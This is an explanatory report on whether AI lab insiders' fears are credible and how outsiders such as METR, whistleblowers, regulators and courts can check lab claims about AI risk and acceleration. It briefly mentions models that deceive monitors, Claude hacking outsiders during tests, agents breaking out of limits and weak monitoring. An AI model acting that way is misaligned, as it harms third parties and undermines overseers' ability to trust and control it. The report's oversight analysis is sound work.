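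Support among AI researchers for slowing AI may have grown since 2023, when about 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents preferred slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two groups answered different questions, so the results only suggest a rise.

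### The public

Ordinary Americans have no access to unreleased models and mostly own little or no stock in AI companies, but they seem to be more frightened than the experts. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 adults YouGov polled in October 2025 thought AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity. Two years earlier, at least half of the AI researchers surveyed had put the chance at 5% or less. "Somewhat likely" could mean almost any probability, so we can't compare the answers exactly.

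Other polls also show that the public is uneasy. In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). In AP-NORC's poll, eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

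Experts are also more hopeful than the public about AI's benefits. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap* reports that in Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys, 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected AI to improve medical care, and 73% and 23% expected it to improve how people do their jobs. Among the experts, those with a commercial stake were less worried about whether companies would develop AI responsibly. About four in ten of those at private companies had little or no confidence that they would, compared with about six in ten of those at universities.

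The public's fear of AI isn't independent confirmation of the insiders' fear, because many people will have learned of the danger from Musk, Altman or Hinton. But people who haven't seen secret models and don't own shares are also afraid, so neither inside knowledge nor self-interest can be the only cause.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

The most direct comparison of insiders and outsiders comes from Anthropic. In August 2026 the company put largely the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and, through the polling firm Morning Consult, to 10,980 American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

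Yet the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. The researchers listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each. If the staff had been thinking of a secret model with extraordinary abilities, more of them should have said that AI could already do the hardest tasks.

People who agree about what AI can do now can still disagree widely about 2030, even without inside knowledge, because they may expect different rates of improvement. Suppose two people both think AI can reliably do a task that takes a person four hours. If one expects that length to double every year, they will predict tasks of 64 hours four years from now, or less than two weeks' work. If the other expects it to double every four months, they will predict tasks of 16,384 hours, or about eight years' work.

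The staff's opinion probably comes largely from daily experience. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Among people who used AI in their jobs, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of the public said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. So the groups agreed about which tasks AI could do but not about how much it helped. Axios described a similar divide in September, reporting that most people found AI little more than "a more clever Google search", while many of those who built it or used it obsessively were afraid of it.

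The sample also makes hidden capabilities a less likely explanation. The employees came from every department, and it is hard to believe that 91% of them, including people in sales and accounts, had seen a secret result that pointed to a Nobel Prize.

Staff who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was about as strong among the public. If the public shared the staff's expectations about AI's abilities, it might share more of their worries about AI's effects.

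This survey has important weaknesses. Employees may have answered about the products Anthropic sells, out of habit or because they couldn't discuss unreleased ones. The eight tasks also couldn't have revealed a model that deceives its monitors or weakens a cipher. More seriously, some secrets concern the rate of progress. An employee who had seen promising early results from a half-trained model could honestly give the same answer as everyone else about today's AI but predict much faster progress by 2030. The survey can't distinguish that employee from a colleague who had extrapolated from a public trend. In November, Mills reported that an unreleased model had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and some laboratory staff may have seen such results coming.

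People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and once they own its shares, they have a financial reason to hope they are right. Comparing Anthropic's staff with programmers at ordinary companies would have removed some of these differences.

A smaller difference between the two samples is that the public could answer "don't know" and the employees couldn't, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the study. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose that answer, depending on the question, and the researchers excluded them from the percentages. Counting them as people who didn't expect a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in late September, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay, the 39% had risen to 44%, still less than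 half of the staff's figure.

The survey measured how capable people expect AI to become, not how much they fear it. Employees could be confident of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 because they are looking forward to it.

### People whose interests changed

Surveys compare people who may differ in many ways besides their financial interests. We can also follow one person whose interests change. For instance, if Hinton's alarm had served Google's interests, we might expect it to fade after he left.

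The worry did not fade. Hinton had joined Google in 2013, when it bought his small company for $44 million, and he was 75 when he resigned. Axios notes that people who left Google over safety had presumably worked there long enough for their shares to vest, so resigning probably cost him little. His change of mind is more persuasive than his departure, since he had reason to think well of his life's work. He was impressed by a Google model that could explain jokes, but his main argument, which anybody could follow, was that identical copies of a digital mind can each learn something different and share it at once, which people can't do.

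Hinton usually gives an estimate of 10% to 20%, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists his estimate as 50%. He explained in 2024 that his own judgement was above 50%, and that he gives a lower figure in public because other experts are less worried. His public figure therefore partly reflects other people's opinions, and counting it alongside theirs would count some of those opinions twice.

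Bengio is a better test of whether someone needs inside access to be worried. He was a professor in Montreal who had paid little attention to the danger until the release of ChatGPT, which anyone could use. By the end of 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, within Amodei's range of 10% to 25%. If secret models or Anthropic's shares had a large effect on Amodei's estimate, it should be much higher than Bengio's. The two men have read many of the same arguments, though, so their estimates are not independent.

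Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk. When he left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign the agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed he would lose the shares he had already earned. The New York Times reported that they were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI dropped its threat to take the shares after the threat became public, and he kept them. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he had seen something frightening at OpenAI, because he was writing detailed forecasts of rapid AI progress in 2021, before he worked there.

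Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure because Axios didn't report how much his unvested shares would have been worth. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," but he still has equity in OpenAI. He could profit if alarm makes AI companies more valuable and lose money if it leads Congress to restrict them. Given what he gave up, his resignation is unlikely to be a publicity stunt for Anthropic. But he had also said that public evidence persuaded him, so his resignation, like Kokotajlo's, doesn't point to a secret discovery.

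Some people have become more worried years after leaving a laboratory. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). By then, whatever he had seen at OpenAI was long out of date.

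Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has never worked at one of these laboratories. He once put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040 at 60%, according to the Limitless Podcast. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a November essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

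AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for Patel's new timeline. This progress is unusually good evidence for an outsider, because mathematicians can check a proof themselves or with software, without trusting the company that produced it. Patel had also discussed the new proofs at length with Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics. His timeline is now close to those of many insiders, and he based it largely on published results.

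Patel isn't completely detached, however. Leaders of AI laboratories appear on his podcast and may tell him things off the air, and his audience probably grows when AI seems important. Besides, he changed his mind about how soon powerful AI will arrive, and someone could accept his dates and still expect the results to be wonderful.

### Who pays the outsiders

Much of the money for AI safety research comes from technology fortunes. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the largest donor, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is another major donor and helped found the Future of Life Institute. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who argued about AI with Amodei and Yudkowsky in 2013, later led Open Philanthropy. He is married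 to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

These connections extend to groups that produce evidence in this debate. Open Philanthropy has funded AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey of researchers, as well as the Forecasting Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, started in 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. A researcher who depends on such donors might find it awkward to conclude that the danger is negligible.

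The donors' influence has limits. The Forecasting Research Institute published the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, which was too low to help anyone who wanted to raise alarm. The Center for AI Safety organised the coalition that attacked Anthropic's safety record days before the company's listing, which could have hurt investors such as Tallinn. Bengio changed his mind two years before LawZero existed. The funding is a better reason to check how researchers worded their questions and chose their samples than to throw out their results.

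How a survey's respondents are chosen can affect how worried they appear more than whether they have money at stake. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a Harvard event on the subject put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average before it began, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The questions differed slightly and were asked more than two years apart, but people who attend an event about extinction are likely to be worried already.

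People who resign in protest are an even more self-selected group. Suppose 10,000 people work at the leading laboratories and 1% of them are terrified. That would allow for 100 resignations, enough to keep the subject in the news for a year, even if the other 9,900 employees were calm. Resignations can also understate fear, because a worried employee with a mortgage and unvested shares may say nothing. An anonymous survey of everyone at several laboratories, using the 2023 question about extinction, would reach both the calm employees and the frightened ones who have stayed.

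## How outsiders can check what insiders say

An anonymous survey would measure how many AI laboratory employees are frightened, but not whether their fears are justified. Outsiders also need ways to test specific claims, and some of the most important ones cannot yet be tested.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models. It is one of the few numbers anyone has put on recursive self-improvement, the first of the two concerns in Amodei's September essay.

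### Testing the 26%

To test the estimate, an outsider would need to know what "led" means and what the 26% is a share of. If a researcher chooses a question, lets Claude run the experiments and then interprets the results, either of them could count as the leader. And if Claude led 26 one-hour tasks while people led 74 ten-hour tasks, Claude led 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the hours.

Checking the ratings would take fairly little work. Anthropic could pick 400 tasks at random and give the records to outside engineers who hadn't seen the models' ratings. At half an hour per task, this would take 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time. If the engineers also arrived at 26%, the sampling error would be about four percentage points either way. A competitor's model could rate the same tasks to show whether Claude rates itself too highly.

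The February figure is a partial check for bias among the raters. Claude's share that month was below 1%, which would have been impossible if the raters had wrongly credited it with 10% of the work that people led. A constant bias of that size therefore can't explain the rise, provided Anthropic measured both months the same way. But the bias could have grown. By August, Claude may have been writing many more of the plans and summaries that the raters read, which could make it seem to lead projects in which people made the important decisions.

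In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which based a claim about automated research partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own tests of the model.

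METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the nearest thing to an outside test of the 26%, though it measures how fast the company's models are improving, not who leads the work. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

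METR's result supports Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't confirm the 26% figure, because Claude could produce the same acceleration by leading a quarter of the work or by helping people with all of it.

Outsiders can get at evidence like this in four main ways:

| Route | Who sees the evidence | Who pays | What the public gets | What happens in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
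| Outside review | Reviewers the company invites | Mostly the reviewers' donors | A report that the company may be able to veto or redact | Each side publishes its view |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | METR's donors, with free computing from Anthropic | Conclusions and some of the evidence | The evaluators can object in public, and the company can end their access |
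| Protected disclosure | Staff, then officials | The employee, in legal costs and career risk | Often nothing, unless officials act | A regulator or court decides |
| Legal liability | Regulators, and investors who sue | Taxpayers and shareholders | Company filings, and documents that emerge in court | A court decides, or the parties settle |

### Reviewing confidential evidence

In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks from its models and gave METR a fuller version. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended was low.

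METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If a more dangerous model would probably have gotten the same reassuring results, those results are weak evidence of safety. METR's conclusion could also soon be out of date, since the next models will be more capable.

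METR saw examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker, but they were missing from the public report, so anyone who read only that version would have been too confident in the monitoring. Anthropic may have withheld the examples for safety, but it also had an interest in leaving them out, and readers can't tell which reason mattered more.

A second difference between the public and private versions is easier to judge. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied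 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was probably true, but it made the speedup sound smaller and more certain than the company privately thought. This suggests that the company does not exaggerate AI's power whenever it can, since it could have rounded the figure up to two.

METR disagreed more seriously about what the acceleration meant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic doesn't have to accept that judgement. When the two sides disagree in this kind of review, both opinions are public, but nobody has the authority to choose between them.

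For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which it called a "relatively lightweight" exercise, and the company could have redacted the review or stopped METR from publishing it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The harsh wording of the published review suggests that the company didn't abuse its power in this case. Still, if a company could quietly veto reviews, the public would see a flattering sample of them. Reviewers could prevent this by announcing each review when it begins, so that people would notice if it never appeared.

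Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with Anthropic, took part in a similar review, the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which looked at the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can look for evidence that a company wouldn't think, or want, to put in a report. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September, and *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

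Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a third-party evaluator, company computers and desks. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes their access to internal tools as close to that of Anthropic's own risk team and reports that the company can't veto their risk analysis. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

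Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge alone is weaker than Amodei's proposal. A company could hire an auditor for a two-week review and truthfully say it had an external auditor, without giving anyone the access an employee has.

The acceleration study gives an early idea of what closer access can achieve. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

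Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is hard to assess, because the redactions protect Anthropic's lead and are also what someone afraid of a race would want. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The public therefore knows roughly what is missing, but has to trust METR about what it means.

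Critics doubt that METR deserves this much trust. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because it isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to follow the rules for accountants. For example, an accountant who had dated or lived with someone at a company couldn't normally audit it.

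Karpf is more worried about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside its staff, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. If they earn the same, he thinks the money will have to come from people invested in the company's success. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the energy company's misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

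The comparison with Enron is only partly fair. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, while METR takes no fee from Anthropic and has publicly called the company's evidence inadequate. But the prospect of a future job could influence an evaluator even without a fee. To address a similar problem in accounting, American law bars a firm from auditing a public company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. AI evaluators could accept a longer waiting period that covered all jobs at the companies they assess.

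Revocable access is harder to fix voluntarily. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Anthropic's main punishment for throwing METR out would be bad publicity. In his second essay, Amodei proposes requiring embedded evaluators by law, which would answer much of this objection if the law also stopped companies from choosing and dismissing their own evaluators.

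Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, whose members often worry about AI. METR's critics therefore disagree about whether it is likely to be too soft on Anthropic or too ready to find danger. No single organisation will satisfy both groups, so it would be better to have several evaluators with different sympathies look at the same evidence. Accenture is a weaker choice for balance than it seems, because it has been Anthropic's business partner since December 2025 and Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators not to depend on the company they assess.

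In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible instead of only a verdict. She wants readers to have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, not that they judged difficult scientific questions correctly. Publishing the evidence would also expose evaluators who were lazy or too friendly. She thinks most of the companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too vague to verify or disprove, so evaluators need to produce new evidence as well as check what they are given. The 26% figure is a good example, because it can't be checked exactly without a definition of "led".

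### What employees can safely report

Employees already have access, so they don't need an invitation to look. Whether they can report what they find depends largely on what it is and whom they tell.

American federal law mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud, so it has covered Anthropic's staff since the company went public. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including violations by private companies. If the case leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money. SEC rules also forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop such reports. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate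 OpenAI for using such agreements.

These laws leave a large gap because a dangerous model isn't necessarily illegal. An employee who finds that a model can help design a pathogen may have no fraud to report if the company hasn't lied to anyone. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to protect people who report AI dangers as well as crimes.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but not proof. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney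 general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power over the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

SB 53's protection for reporting a danger covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon, or a contractor who noticed the same problem, might not qualify. It also doesn't cover telling a journalist or posting on X, although the 2024 Right to Warn letter had called for protection for going public when other channels failed.

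Officials may therefore learn things that the public doesn't. From 2027, California's attorney general has to publish an annual summary of the reports without identifying anyone. If 40 employees reported serious dangers in a year, the public would at least know that more than a few people who had resigned were worried. A summary with no reports would be harder to interpret, since employees might have seen nothing to report or might not have trusted the reporting system.

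### Legal liability for false statements

A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about the main risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration document contains a materially false or misleading statement, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The legal protection that public companies usually have for forecasts doesn't apply to an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore had far more to lose from a false statement in its October prospectus than from one in an interview.

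Shareholders often sue over dangers that a company left out, but rarely over dangers it exaggerated, so lawyers list nearly everything that could go wrong. A frightening risk section in a company's filing is therefore weak evidence that its executives are frightened. The specific facts in the filing are more useful, as is whether it says a problem "could happen" or "has happened". In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing a data-security risk as hypothetical when it had allegedly already found a problem. An AI company that warned investors its models "might" escape from a test, when they already had, could face the same kind of claim.

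OpenAI hasn't sold shares to the public, so outsiders have no equivalent document from it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. It confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). This is close to the approach Karpf and Lina Khan prefer.

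Outside evaluators depend on a company's cooperation, but the FTC can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it if the company refuses to comply. The agency can also act against a deceptive claim without proving intent to deceive. But what it collects normally stays confidential unless it brings a case, so an investigation that ends without one may tell the public almost nothing. The FTC is also looking for broken promises to consumers. It could check whether a company ran the tests it advertised, but it can't easily establish whether an executive was right to put the chance of extinction at 10%.

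SB 53 deals with such statements more directly. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. In principle this covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers. That is a small sum for a company like Anthropic, but a public finding that it had lied about safety would hurt it much more.

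Companies can reduce their legal exposure by promising less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers criticisms of Anthropic by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, including that the company wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Calvin says the framework contains no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. Both could be right, since a company that risks a penalty for breaking its promises has a reason to make flexible ones.

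Interpretations are even harder to punish. Calvin also criticises Anthropic for telling Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from this, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. Public criticism probably changed the company's position, because a court would have had trouble calling a disputed interpretation a lie.

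### Findings too dangerous to publish

Some evidence, such as instructions for breaking a cipher or making a pathogen, can't safely be disclosed by any of these routes. But a company can often prove that it has a dangerous ability without revealing how the ability works.

Claims about code-breaking are the easiest to check. If a company says it can find the prime factors of large numbers, an outsider could send it the number 8,051, and the company could reply with 83 and 97. The outsider can confirm the answer by multiplying them, without learning anything about the method. A real test would use a number hundreds of digits long, chosen by the outsider. Anthropic and OpenAI could take such a test in front of officials and independent cryptographers, who could then announce how serious the weaknesses found in 2026 are. If the companies can't yet carry out a full attack, they could demonstrate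 one on a deliberately weakened system, as outsiders did with HAWK.

A company can also use a cryptographic hash to prove later that it had a result by a certain date. The hash Charles Hoskinson posted revealed the lattice paper's title because people could guess titles until one matched. Adding a long random string to the title before hashing it would have prevented this. A hash proves only that a document existed, so someone still has to check whether its contents are true.

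Claims about biology are harder to check, because nobody should test a model's recipe for a pathogen by making the pathogen. Researchers can instead give volunteers a harmless task that needs similar skills and compare those who use the model with those who don't. They can publish the number of volunteers and the size of the difference, while government scientists check the details in private.

Companies can usually describe a model's misbehaviour in numbers. They could report how many tasks their agents attempted, how often the agents broke out of their limits, what share of those cases the monitors caught and how long staff took to respond. Publishing these figures wouldn't help an attacker much, and it would stop a company from presenting only a few alarming or reassuring examples.

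Secrecy is easier to accept when someone can check the reason for it. When developers redact the safety documents that SB 53 requires, they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why. Evaluators could go further by labelling each redaction as protecting either the public or a commercial secret. The acceleration study shows that the two reasons can overlap, but readers would at least know which one the company was relying on.

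Anthropic could publish most of what outsiders need to check the 26% figure without endangering anyone. It could define "led" and report the number of tasks, how it weighted them and how often human raters agreed with Claude. These details would reveal very little about how to build a better model. The task records are more sensitive, but METR's staff already work in the building and could check a random sample.
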